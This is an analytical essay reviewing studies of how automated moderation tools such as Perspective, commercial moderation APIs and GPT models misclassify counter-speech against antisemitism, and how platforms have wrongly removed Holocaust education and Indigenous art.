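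The researchers report only overall results for Perspective, from a test in February 2022, seven months before Mihaljević and Steffen presented their German study. They use the F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of relevant texts it finds.

| Perspective's F1 score | Hateful sentences | Harmless sentences |
|---|---|---|
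| German | 84.1 | 54.9 |
| Italian | 69.6 | 61.2 |
| Portuguese | 84.2 | 47.6 |

Perspective's German scores are almost the same as the research model's (82.6 and 55.2). That model lost many points on counter-speech, and Perspective may have too, or it may have misjudged other harmless sentences. Perspective's toxicity scores are inflated in German. If its identity attack scores were also badly inflated, we would expect it to flag more harmless sentences in German than in the other two languages, and so to score unusually low on them. Its German score for harmless sentences is between the other two, so the table gives no sign of a problem with this attribute that is specific to German. This is only weak evidence, because the three sets of sentences differ.

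The German sentences are public, so until Perspective closes, anyone can send it the denouncements that mention Jews and the hateful statements about Jews, and compare the actual scores.

### Five services and five million queries

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues audited the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, as well as Perspective and the text moderation service in Google's Natural Language API. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024. Researchers already knew that freely available hate speech models had these biases. In *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025), a Weizenbaum Institute interview about the audit, Hartmann says it was important to find out whether companies selling moderation had fixed them.

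The researchers used four datasets of texts labelled hateful or harmless. One was Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had also used to train Perspective. HateXplain consists of short texts with mostly explicit hate, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. ToxiGen is partly machine-generated and avoids slurs; one example is the claim that people's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin.

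| | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |

(The 33.2% for OpenAI doesn't fit the accuracy of 70.3% that the researchers also report. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, that accuracy would require OpenAI to miss about 54%.)

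Perspective wrongly flagged almost none of the harmless texts in ToxiGen but missed three quarters of the hateful ones. On HateXplain, it wrongly flagged more than two in five harmless texts. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the texts, and a low one doesn't contradict HateCheck's results. If one in a hundred harmless texts denounced hate and Perspective flagged 83% of those, they would add only 0.83 percentage points to the overall false positive rate. A site could therefore have a rate of 1.2% and still flag most of its counter-speech.

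Google's text moderation service produced the most extreme result. It flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 texts about Jews as toxic, although only half of the 400 were hateful. At least 185 of the 200 harmless texts were therefore flagged, so the flags would have barely helped a moderator tell hateful texts from harmless ones.

However, how the researchers turned Google's scores into a verdict may have contributed. Google's service scores a text in many categories, and the researchers took the highest score among the categories they considered relevant. Their list for Google includes "Religion & belief", "Health", "Politics" and "War & conflict". If they used all of these, a harmless text about Judaism would count as toxic because it was about religion.

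Several of their other findings fit this explanation. Google's service also did very badly on harmless texts about disability, which it could easily have classified as being about health. The words that contributed most to its false flags, such as "weapon", "mormon", "hindu" and "tax", look more like topics than insults. The service may therefore have correctly identified the texts' topics. Sites that treat every category as a sign of abuse would still hide harmless texts about Jews, but the solution would be to ignore the irrelevant categories rather than retrain the model.

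### Swapping one group for another

Hartmann and colleagues also tested how much identity terms matter by swapping one for another in otherwise identical sentences. They used 34 terms, comparing "Jews" and "Muslims" with "Christians", for example, and "gay" with "straight". This produced almost 26,000 pairs from the Jigsaw templates described by Dixon and colleagues, and about 9,000 from HateXplain.

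In one example, "Being Jewish is fun" got an average score of 0.40 across the services, compared with 0.42 for "Being Muslim is fun" and 0.36 for "Being Christian is fun". Text about most minority groups scored higher than text about the majority group they were compared with, though some differences were small and text about Latino and Asian people often scored lower. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, a particularly large effect. Amazon's service reacted most strongly to Jewish and Muslim terms, while OpenAI's showed the least bias overall.

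The comparison with Christians probably understates the effect of mentioning Jews at all, because "Christian" is also an identity term. The same fact could explain a result that puzzled the researchers. Google's service had flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, but changing "Muslim" to "Christian" barely changed its scores. If the category for religion caused the flags, both words would trigger it.

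Both sentences in each pair express the same attitude, so the swaps measure sensitivity to vocabulary and can't show whether a classifier recognises stance. They show that classifiers other than Perspective are also sensitive to group names, which makes the same errors likely there too.

### How much of the evidence is about counter-speech

To find out which words caused the mistakes, the researchers calculated Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players according to how much each contributes. Here, a word's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's score when the word appears instead of a blank, across many combinations of the other words.

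In the misclassified texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain, identity terms contributed heavily to false flags at several services. "Jews" was among the top five words behind OpenAI's false flags in HateXplain, and 26 of the top 50 words for Google were identity terms. For Perspective, the top five words behind its false flags in HateXplain were "gay", a swear word, "loser", "coward" and "balls".

Two of the researchers then read 928 wrongly flagged texts, a 5% sample, and used the Shapley values to classify the likely cause of each error.

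| Share of each service's false flags | Perspective | Google | OpenAI | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Negation | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 6% | 18% | 15% | 20% | 27% |
| Description of a hateful topic without endorsing it | 16% | 35% | 12% | 16% | 9% |
| Harmless use of a slur | 23% | 5% | 13% | 16% | 16% |
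| Actually hateful, in the researchers' view | 13% | 3% | 10% | 3% | 2% |

These counts are the audit's only quantitative evidence on counter-speech, and they cover between 55 and 85 texts across all five services. The audit also includes an example of wrongly flagged counter-speech that shows how much each word contributed, but one example can't establish how common the problem is. The coding of what caused false flags was also fairly subjective, with a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.84 for the antisemitism label in the German study.

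More importantly, the table shows what share of the false flags was counter-speech, not what share of counter-speech the services flagged. For example, a service might wrongly flag 100 of 1,000 harmless texts, including nine pieces of counter-speech. If the 1,000 texts contain ten pieces of counter-speech, the service flagged 90% of them. If they contain 300, it flagged 3%, compared with 13% of the other harmless texts. Hartmann and colleagues don't report how much counter-speech the datasets contain.

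The audit therefore supports the claim that all five services wrongly flag some counter-speech, but not the abstract's stronger claim that they "overmoderate" it as a category. It doesn't test stance blindness, because it never compares texts that criticize prejudice with texts that endorse it.

The researchers mixed HateXplain's texts about Jews with an equal number of texts drawn at random from the whole dataset. Google's service scored a hateful text higher than a harmless one in only 31% of pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. This doesn't establish that criticism of antisemitism scores higher than antisemitism, because a harmless text need not criticise anything. The service's sensitivity to religion as a topic could also produce the wrong order in this mixture, even if it ranked the texts about Jews correctly among themselves.

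### Combining realistic texts with stance labels

HateCheck has the advantage of keeping the hateful phrase nearly the same while changing its function. Angrier writers or a different platform can't explain why Perspective flagged the denouncements, though these are the main difficulties with the German corpus. But HateCheck's denouncements are all clear and take a few standard forms. It doesn't include sarcastic replies to conspiracy theories, objections that come in the fifth sentence of a long comment, or criticism that repeats no hateful phrase, such as the sentence about the Holocaust's contempt for humanity.

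The datasets in the five-service audit contain much more variety, including the spelling mistakes, jokes and confused arguments that moderators deal with. But their labels only separate hateful texts from harmless ones, and the harmless texts range from counter-speech to remarks about football. Average results can therefore hide a severe failure on the small share of texts that criticise hate.

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) comes closer to what users experience, because it tested AutoMod, the moderation tool of the live-streaming site Twitch, in working chat channels. AutoMod missed up to 94% of the hateful messages in some datasets, but removed all of them once the researchers added slurs. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or empower people. These percentages are the worst results, not averages, and teaching people about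 a slur isn't quite the same as denouncing someone who uses it. Still, a tool that depends this heavily on slurs will probably block critics who quote them and let politely worded hatred through.

Labelling stance in an existing dataset would be a fairly easy improvement. Hartmann and colleagues had two people read 928 false flags. If those readers had also read a random sample of harmless texts that the services did not flag, the researchers could have estimated how much counter-speech each service got right. Adding a sample of hateful texts about the same groups, and using the original scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, would have let them test directly for stance blindness and inversion at all five companies.

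## Quoting hate in order to reject it: the Stanford experiments

Gligorić and colleagues at Stanford compared counter-speech with the hate that provokes it, which the five-service audit never did. For their paper, published in June 2024, they collected hateful statements together with replies that reject them, and ran both through Perspective, three OpenAI language models and two freely available hate speech classifiers. All of these models are now old, including GPT-4, the strongest. But the researchers also tried to explain the errors, by testing whether a model that wrongly flags a reply has mistaken a mention of hateful language for its use.

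### Why replies repeat what they reject

It is hard to reject a claim without stating it. In the study's pair about Jews and greed, the person who answers "Jews are born greedy" has to repeat the slander before blaming it on medieval prejudice and denying that it has any basis in how Jews handle money.

To see how common this is, the researchers measured the longest run of words that each reply shared with the statement it answered. The average across 1,826 pairs was 3.4 words. The pairs include false claims about COVID vaccines as well as hate speech, and the paper gives no separate figure for hate speech or for mismatched pairs. Two unrelated comments about vaccines could easily both contain "the vaccine is a", so some of the overlap may be ordinary grammar. But two annotators read 160 of the texts and found that the original statements always used the shared words, while the replies only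 mentioned them.

Some replies repeat almost none of the hateful statement they answer. One of the datasets behind the study includes the claim that Jews inherit malevolence through blood. The expert who answered it wrote about the history of "scientific" racism and mentioned the idea of a "jewish race" only in the last sentence. A classifier that reacts to vocabulary could still flag this reply, because it contains "racism" and "superiority of the white race".

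### Polite replies written by experts

The hate speech pairs came from two earlier projects. Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, asked 20 experts from two non-governmental organisations to answer typical hateful statements about nine groups, including Jews, and to invent further pairs. This produced 880 pairs. Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2021), in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech*, had one expert answer 50 anti-Muslim statements and 144 others, some antisemitic. Both projects also produced machine-written replies, but the Stanford team used only the human ones.

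This choice of texts removes a main difficulty with the German study, where the critics may have been ruder than the antisemites. Organisations that train people to answer hate tell them to stay calm and give evidence. Chung and colleagues print a reply that calls a commenter a "stupid backwards thinking idiot" as an example of what not to write. If a classifier flags replies written to these standards, abusive language can't be the reason.

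The disadvantage is that most of these exchanges never happened. The hateful statements are mostly blunt and name their target, as in "Islam is a disease", so the experiments provide little evidence about coded language. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, a 2025 survey, criticizes researchers for repeatedly reworking a few fairly old counter-speech datasets. A model that does well on them may do much worse on sarcastic replies full of spelling mistakes.

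The sample was also small. The error rates for hate detection are all multiples of one ninetieth, so they seem to come from 90 replies and 90 hateful statements. At that size, one more misclassified reply raises the error rate by 1.1 percentage points.

### Error rates on the two tasks

In the first task, the researchers told a language model that a text contained possibly hateful language, defined use and mention, and asked which one applied. GPT-4 misclassified 20% of the replies as use and 4.4% of the hateful statements as mention. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rates were 6.8% and 20%.

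In the second task, they defined hateful content as whatever "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on characteristics such as race or religion, then asked whether the text was hateful. The prompt didn't mention quotation or counter-speech. They also tested Perspective and the two free classifiers on this task, since those need no prompt.

| | Replies flagged as hateful | Hateful statements flagged |
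|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 22.2% |
| Perspective, insult | 4.4% | 38.9% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20.0% | 63.3% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21.1% | 66.7% |
| RoBERTa hate speech | 17.8% | 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 25.6% | 86.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 80.0% |

With its identity attack score, Perspective wrongly flagged about one reply in five and missed a third of the hateful statements. GPT-4 did better on both counts, wrongly flagging 8.9% of the replies and missing 20% of the hateful statements. However, 8.9% is only eight replies, and the researchers' margin of error is five percentage points either way.

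Perspective was therefore partly blind to stance, but it flagged hateful statements about three times as often as replies. GPT-4 flagged them nine times as often.

We can also rule out an inversion on identity attack in this sample. Across all pairings of a hateful statement with a reply, Perspective flagged the hateful statement and passed the reply in 53% (0.667 × 0.789). The hateful statement must have scored higher in those pairings, so it scored higher at least 53% of the time. The paper doesn't give Perspective's threshold, but this argument works for any threshold.

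ToxiGen HateBERT is the exception in the table. It flagged 22 of the 90 replies and 20 of the 90 hateful statements, so it showed almost complete stance blindness at the single threshold tested. The difference of two texts is too small to count as an inversion.

These results don't contradict the German ones, because coded antisemitism lowered the antisemites' scores there. The Stanford pairs contain little or no coded hate, so they were easier for Perspective to classify. Perspective also did much better on them than on HateCheck, where it flagged 83% of the denouncements. One likely reason is that HateCheck's sentences are only about nine words long, including a whole hateful phrase, while the experts' replies could be several sentences long.

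### Does misreading a quotation cause the false flag?

The researchers argue that models flag replies because they misclassify mention as use. To test this, they checked whether a model was more likely to flag a reply in the second task if it had misclassified that reply in the first. With hate speech and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misclassified and 4.5% of those it had classified correctly, a difference far too large to be chance.

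For hate speech alone, the evidence is much weaker.

| Hate speech replies wrongly flagged | Misread as use | Read correctly | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 53.1% | 10.3% | below 0.001 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.4% | 7.0% | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 | 12.5% | 6.9% | 0.37 |

GPT-4's percentages fit four flagged replies out of 32 and four out of 58. The gap could easily be due to chance. The numbers are also hard to reconcile with the first task, where an error rate of 20% implies that GPT-4 misread 18 replies, not 32. GPT-4's strong result therefore comes from misinformation about vaccines, and we can't be sure it carries over to hate.

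Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that one error causes the other, since a vaguely worded reply could be hard to classify on both tasks. There are signs of this in the misinformation data, where the researchers compared the words used in replies that GPT-4 classified correctly and incorrectly. GPT-4 tended to classify replies containing "fake", "lies" or "misleading" correctly, but was more likely to label those containing "please", "vaccine" or "gene therapy" as misinformation. It seems to have classified forceful disagreement more accurately than polite correction.

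Hate speech classifiers may have the opposite weakness. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) found that these classifiers often confuse hatefulness with negative emotion, and warned that they might flag people who express anger at hate. If both findings hold generally, critics risk being misclassified whatever their tone, because language models may label calm corrections as misinformation and classifiers may label angry ones as hate.

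### Quotation marks

GPT-4 wrongly flagged 28.6% of the hate speech replies that contained quotation marks and 7.2% of those without them, even though quotation marks are the clearest sign that the words belong to somebody else.

But the percentages imply that only seven of the 90 replies contained quotation marks. GPT-4 flagged two of those seven and six of the other 83. One fewer mistake among the seven would have halved their rate. The researchers report a p-value of 0.056 from a chi-squared test, which is unreliable with so few cases. An exact test gives about 0.12.

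GPT-4 also wrongly flagged more of the misinformation replies that contained quotation marks (25%) than of those that didn't (9.8%, p = 0.027). Probably only about 20 replies had quotation marks. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people put the harshest language in quotation marks to distance themselves from it. If so, the quoted words might cause the wrong flags, while the marks themselves might have no effect or even slightly reduce them. Scoring the same replies with and without the marks would separate the two effects.

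The problem continued after GPT-4. Wang and Song (2026) found in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* that one of four recent language models wrongly flagged 27 of 173 denouncements that quote hate, even though it identified the quotation in its written explanations.

### Replies that defend Jews

The models misjudged replies about Jews more often than replies about any other group.

| Target of the hateful statement | Replies flagged by GPT-4 | Replies flagged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Hateful statements flagged by GPT-3.5 Turbo |
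|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 12.2% | 14.2% | 98.1% |
| People of colour | 9.1% | 9.1% | 72.7% |
| Muslims | 4.8% | 6.8% | 85.5% |
| LGBT+ people | 2.2% | 6.8% | 80.5% |
| Disabled people | 0.0% | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| Women | 1.2% | 2.4% | 85.7% |
| Migrants | 0.8% | 0.4% | 53.6% |
| Other | 1.8% | 0.9% | 56.3% |

The rates for Jews fit 13 of 107 replies for GPT-4 and 15 of 106 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so this breakdown must come from a larger set than the 90 replies behind the headline figures. The larger set also seems to have been easier, since GPT-4's headline rate of 8.9% is higher than its rate for every group except Jews and people of colour.

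GPT-3.5 Turbo caught almost every antisemitic statement, but only about half of the statements against migrants. The difference between the share of hateful statements flagged and the share of replies flagged was 84 percentage points for Jews and 53 for migrants, and only disabled people had a larger difference than Jews. The model was therefore not especially blind to stance when the subject was Jews. It seems to have flagged anything about Jews more readily, which protects them better from hate but also gets more of their defenders' replies flagged. The researchers don't give GPT-4's detection rates by group, so we can't tell whether the same was true of it.

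Gligorić and colleagues conclude that the models treat the mere mention of certain identity terms as impermissible. The hashtag experiment on the German posts fits that conclusion, but the breakdown can't prove it, because the texts about each group were different. If the experts were answering crueller statements about Jews than about migrants, their replies would have repeated crueller phrases. Swapping group names in the same replies would be a better test. Wang and Song swapped them in HateCheck's sentences and found that most of the differences in false positives between groups disappeared. HateCheck's English sentences don't cover Jews, though, so this gap remains unexplained.

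### Explaining the distinction in the prompt

Perspective accepts no instructions, but a language model does. The researchers therefore tried to reduce the errors by rewriting GPT-4's prompt.

One version added a rule that a text is not hateful if it only mentions hateful language to debunk it. Another added five worked examples. The full version combined the rule and the examples with definitions of use and mention, and asked the model to reason step by step, first deciding whether the text used or mentioned the hateful language and then classifying the text.

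| Prompt for GPT-4 | Replies flagged as hateful | Hateful statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| With the rule | 5.4% | 79.8% |
| With worked examples | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| Full version | 1.6% | 77.6% |

The full version removed more than four fifths of the false positives, and detection of real hate fell by only 2.4 percentage points. (One reply in 90 would be 1.1% and two would be 2.2%, so the 1.6% can't come from the original 90 replies alone.)

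The well-chosen worked examples include "Gay people are a burden to our society" both as a hateful statement and inside a reply that calls the claim incredibly ignorant. Jigsaw's repair of Perspective lacked this kind of contrast.

However, the example replies reject the hateful idea explicitly. One includes the words "I completely disapprove", and the other includes the statement that such discrimination "has no place in our world". A model could learn from them that a phrase of disapproval makes a text harmless, without learning much about the general difference between mentioning a hateful idea and expressing it. The improvement might then be smaller for a reply without such a phrase, such as "Where did you read that?"

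Part of the improvement may also have come from removing an ambiguity, since GPT-4's original prompt didn't specify how to treat quoted hate. Gligorić and colleagues similarly recommend that developers state explicitly how a classifier should treat mentioned language. A site can do this with a paragraph of text, which is much easier than collecting new training data.

Whether the trade is worth it depends on how much counter-speech a site gets. Suppose a site receives 1,000 hateful comments and 1,000 replies that reject hate. With the full prompt, it would wrongly flag about 73 fewer replies but miss about 24 more hateful comments. With only 100 replies, it would wrongly flag about seven fewer and still miss the extra 24 hateful comments. The errors avoided equal the errors added when hateful comments outnumber replies by about three to one. A site might still prefer the full prompt at higher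 ratios if it thinks silencing a critic is worse than missing a hateful comment.

The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo are a reason to test such a prompt for each task before using it. On hate speech, the full version cut false positives by 78% and correct detections by only 4%. On misinformation, it cut false positives by 73%, but it also cut correct detections by 27%.

### Hate that poses as counter-speech

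The researchers raise a serious objection to their own remedy. If a moderation system allows hateful language whenever it appears in counter-speech, people can disguise hate as counter-speech. Someone might write, "It's a terrible stereotype that Jews are greedy. Funny how it keeps turning out to be true." The first sentence mentions the slander and condemns it, much like the replies in the worked examples, but the second endorses it.

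The experiments don't show how often GPT-4 would misjudge texts that quote a slander approvingly or only pretend to reject it, because the sample that the annotators checked contained none. Every hateful statement in it used the hateful language, and every reply mentioned that language in order to reject it, so a model could have done well just by recognising mention. The drop in detection from 80% to 77.6% under the new prompt was therefore measured when nobody was trying to exploit the prompt, and it would probably be larger on a real site.

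Sincere counter-speech can also cause harm. Gligorić and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer to challenge posts by their political opponents, and warn that counter-speech can become a way of harassing those opponents. TikTok's rules, as quoted in the paper, protect only "non-harassing counter speech", so a prompt that exempts all debunking would be more permissive than TikTok's rules.

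Slurs are another difficult case. A person who writes out a slur in full to condemn it is mentioning the word rather than using it, but readers may still find it hurtful, especially when the writer could have used a milder substitute. Whether this is acceptable can also depend on who is writing, which a classifier can't determine from the text alone. People disagree about these cases, so a better explanation of use and mention won't settle them.

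One response is to separate the questions that a single verdict combines. *xList-Hate* (2026) proposes a checklist for hate speech. One item is whether the writer seems to advocate the hateful message or is quoting, reporting or satirising it. Another is whether a reasonable member of the targeted group would feel attacked or demeaned because of their identity. The comment about the stereotype that "keeps turning out to be true" might pass the first test if a model treated the condemnation as sincere, but it should still fail the second. A sincere reply that quotes something vicious might also fail the second, so a site would still have to decide which answer counts for more.

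## Removed posts: Holocaust education, Indigenous art and the law

The studies so far scored texts without removing any. Moderation systems on large platforms have made the same kind of mistake, treating material about hatred as hatred, and have taken down history lessons, Holocaust education and art about the abuse of Indigenous children. It is often unclear whether software or a person made the mistake, and the published accounts don't link these cases to Perspective.

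### YouTube and the history teachers

In June 2019 YouTube banned videos that glorify Nazi ideology or deny the Holocaust. YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* added that some videos could stay up because they "aim to condemn or expose hate".

On the day the rules came in, Scott Allsop, a history teacher at a British school in Romania, got an email saying that YouTube had permanently suspended his channel for hate speech. The channel offered revision videos for school exams, according to Roberts in *Teacher's GCSE history videos banned over 'hate speech'*. A small part of it dealt with Nazi Germany and included footage of speeches by Hitler and Goebbels. Allsop knew of two other history teachers who had lost their channels the same day. YouTube restored his channel after he appealed.

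Allsop assumed an algorithm had found the videos. But YouTube said people had reviewed every video it removed in the sweep, according to a Washington Post report republished by NDTV. Both could be right. Software may have flagged the footage and a person may then have approved its removal, in which case human review didn't prevent the mistake.

YouTube also removed a video by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an anti-hate group that had lobbied Google for years to act against white supremacists. In it, a journalist interviews the Holocaust denier David Irving. The group appealed, and YouTube restored the video several days later with a warning label.

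These two removals need different remedies. The group described its video as an exploration of Irving's views and why they are problematic, so a system that understood the whole video could have recognised the criticism. But a teacher and a neo-Nazi can upload the same recording of a Hitler speech. The teacher's criticism is in the lesson around the recording, so a classifier that judges only the words spoken in the clip cannot tell the two uploads apart, however well it understands stance.

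### Holocaust education on Facebook and Instagram

Facebook banned Holocaust denial in October 2020. A day later, it removed an old post by Izabella Tabarovsky, a Jewish journalist who writes about the Holocaust in Soviet territories. JTA's *Social media companies say they ban Holocaust denial* reports that the post promoted her article, whose headline began "Most Jews Weren't Murdered In Death Camps." The article argued that Holocaust remembrance neglects the millions whom the Nazis killed elsewhere, including her relatives at Babyn Yar.

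On its own, the first sentence of the headline looks a lot like Holocaust denial, so software may well have misread it. But Facebook never explained the removal, and we don't know whether a person was involved. Tabarovsky couldn't recall being offered an appeal. Facebook restored the post more than six months later, after JTA asked about it.

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum told JTA that Facebook often rejected its advertisements, including one with a historical image of children wearing the yellow star. The museum wanted to explain the star's history because protesters against vaccines and Brexit had started wearing it. Appeals could take days, and by then public attention had often moved on. Facebook also shut down the account of a Norwegian Holocaust research centre for five days, along with those of 12 employees. A spokesperson couldn't say whether the error was technical or human.

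The Auschwitz-Birkenau museum, however, told JTA that none of its posts had been blocked. These reports establish that the problem recurred, but not what share of Holocaust education content the platforms removed.

The case closest to criticism of antisemitism comes from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its decision *Responding to antisemitism* describes a video that a user in Turkey posted in January 2023. The video begins with the rapper Ye saying he likes Hitler and denying that Hitler killed six million Jews. It then cuts to a man who appears to be a television reporter, angrily recalling the family members he lost in the Holocaust. Meta removed the video and restored it only after the Board raised the case. It is unclear from the decision whether software or a person removed it.

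### The wampum belt

The Board published a much fuller account of one removal. In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional work of woven shells used to record stories and agreements. The belt commemorated the children of the Kamloops residential school in Canada, where a First Nation had announced the discovery of unmarked graves. The artist called it "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", after a phrase by the army officer who founded the first federal boarding school for Indigenous children in the United States.

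According to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt*, two of Meta's classifiers led to the post's removal. The first assessed the content, and its confidence that the post broke the rules was not very high. The second predicted that the post might reach a large audience, so the system sent it to a human reviewer, who removed it. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer also judged it to be hate speech. No user had reported the post. Meta restored it after the Board selected the case, but didn't tell the artist for another month.

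People removed the post showing the belt after software flagged it. The classifier that assessed the post was fairly cautious, but the post went to a reviewer because it was likely to be popular. Sending likely popular posts to reviewers makes sense for limiting the spread of hate, but it also exposes successful counter-speech to more chances of a mistake.

The artist put the title in quotation marks and wrote that the "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story". Meta told the Board that a reviewer could have reached the right decision from that statement without knowing the phrase's history. It couldn't explain why two reviewers got it wrong, because moderators don't record their reasons. The Board suspected that the reviewers had too little time or training. Meta's internal guidance also told moderators to remove hateful language when the writer's intent was unclear, and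 gave them little help in recognising counter-speech.

### When half the flags fall on counter-speech

A site can make many such mistakes even if its classifier usually distinguishes hate from opposition to it. In the Stanford experiments, Perspective's identity attack score flagged 66.7% of the hateful statements and 21.1% of the replies that rejected them. At those rates, a thread with 100 hateful comments and 300 opposing replies would have about 67 hateful comments and 63 replies flagged. Nearly half of the flags would fall on counter-speech, even though a hateful comment is about three times as likely to be flagged as a reply.

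With r replies for every hateful comment, counter-speech receives this share of the flags:

0.211r / (0.667 + 0.211r).

| Replies to 100 hateful comments | Hateful comments flagged | Replies flagged | Share of flags on counter-speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 2 | 3% |
| 100 | 67 | 21 | 24% |
| 300 | 67 | 63 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 67 | 211 | 76% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row, but the share is highest where most people object to the hate. Moderators who see only the flags could therefore easily mistake a community that is objecting to hate for a hateful one.

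The mix of counter-speech and antisemitic comments varies in real threads. In the Berlin project's comment sections, about 8% of the British and French comments contained counter-speech, and about 6% of the comments in all three languages were recognisably antisemitic without context. At that ratio, roughly 30% of these flags would fall on counter-speech. Perspective would probably catch fewer of the antisemitic comments than in the Stanford sample, because many only hint at their meaning. That would raise the share of flags falling on counter-speech, though false flags on unrelated comments would lower it.

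Human review can prevent many wrongful removals. Suppose moderators read all 130 flagged comments in the first example and judge nine in ten correctly. They remove about 60 hateful comments and six counter-speech replies, so counter-speech falls from nearly half of the flags to about a tenth of the removals. About 40 hateful comments remain in the thread, because moderators wrongly keep about seven and never see the 33 that the classifier missed.

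If the six people appeal and a second moderator is also right nine times in ten, on average fewer than one reply stays down. That assumes the two moderators' mistakes are independent, which they may not be. The two people who judged the wampum belt worked in the same region, far from North America, and presumably followed the same guidance. In a 2025 case from Argentina, the Oversight Board considered a poem posted as a series of images and containing reclaimed slurs. The reviewer couldn't open the whole series, which made it "virtually impossible" to see that the rules allowed the slurs. Another reviewer with the same limited view would probably have made the same mistake.

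The Board picks cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often double errors happen. Meta's appeals give a rough idea of the possible scale. In an earlier case about a meme mocking denial of the Armenian genocide, the Board had asked Meta to let users say in their appeals that they were condemning hate or joking. According to the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board’s Impact on Meta* (2024), Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals in February 2024. Eight in ten people who appealed used the new option, and one in five of those chose "to raise awareness". That suggests around 1.1 million such appeals that month.

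Many of those people were presumably wrong or lying. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork* (2021) describes a 2018 experiment in which people could explain their second appeals in a text box. Only 2% of their explanations supported reversing the decision. Even if only 2% of the 1.1 million appeals were justified, that would be about 22,000 wrongly removed posts in one month.

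Platforms sometimes accept more mistakes on purpose. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence its software needed to act on posts. Jewish Insider (2024) reports that Meta then removed a video of Hamas taking an Israeli woman hostage, posted by a user who urged people to watch it to understand the threats Israel faced. Meta applied its rule against footage of terrorist attacks, not its rules on hate speech, but the problem is similar because the user was drawing attention to an atrocity, not celebrating it.

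### Lower ranking, self-censorship and skewed research

A platform can also leave a post up and show it to fewer people. YouTube began limiting recommendations and comments on supremacist videos in 2017, and views of them fell by 80% on average. In 2019 it reported that a similar change for "borderline" videos had more than halved the time Americans spent watching them through recommendations. Both figures cover whole categories, and YouTube doesn't say how many of the videos criticised what they showed. If YouTube put a critic's video in one of these categories by mistake, the critic could lose much of the audience and might never find out.

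Self-censorship is even harder to observe. The Oversight Board warned that when people are raising awareness of atrocities, telling them their posts are hate speech "may lead to self-censorship". This is plausible, but the Board offered no measurements. Mistaken removals may also make some people angry enough to post more.

Meta used to remove an Iranian protest slogan that literally means "Death to Khamenei", then the country's supreme leader. After Meta allowed the slogan in January 2023, posts containing it rose by nearly 30% in a sample of Instagram accounts. Some of that rise may be posts that Meta would previously have deleted, and the protests may also have affected it, so the figure doesn't measure self-censorship alone.

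A platform with a fixed threshold could run a better test by comparing how much people posted in the month after their counter-speech scored just above or just below it. The two groups would be nearly identical except that one had lost a post. The platform would also need to count people who give up before posting. In one 12-week period in 2023, Meta warned users about more than 100 million posts that were likely to break its rules, giving them a chance to delete and rewrite the posts. If a critic deletes a post after such a warning, the removal statistics don't include it.

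Large organisations can protect their posts by having platforms approve them in advance, but somebody arguing with a Holocaust denier in a comment section can't. The World Jewish Congress told JTA that it sends the posts for its annual Holocaust remembrance campaign to the platforms for approval before publishing them.

The same errors can lead researchers to mistake critics of antisemitism for antisemites. Mihaljević and Steffen cite a project that used Perspective to identify antisemitic and Islamophobic texts on the forum 4chan, and then used those texts to detect hateful images. 4chan probably contains little criticism of antisemitism, so the damage there may be small, but it could be large on German Twitter. By the estimates above, the keyword search in the German study found about 160 critical tweets and 36 affirmative ones. If a researcher kept only the high-scoring tweets and the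 classifier was blind to stance, about four fifths of that sample would be criticism.

Trends over time could also be wrong. An antisemitic incident usually provokes objections, and a stance-blind classifier would count those objections as a rise in antisemitism.

### What the law requires

Whether a text is legal under German criminal law depends on its purpose. Section 86a of the Criminal Code bans the public use of Nazi symbols, and Section 130 covers Holocaust denial. Both sections exempt civic education, art, science, teaching and reporting on current or historical events. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the ban on symbols doesn't cover crossed-out swastikas, because they clearly express opposition to Nazism.

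A classifier that scores only the text can't take into account who posted something and why, as a court can. The exemption protects people only from prosecution. A German teacher may legally show pupils a Hitler speech, but a platform can set stricter rules than the criminal law and remove the video.

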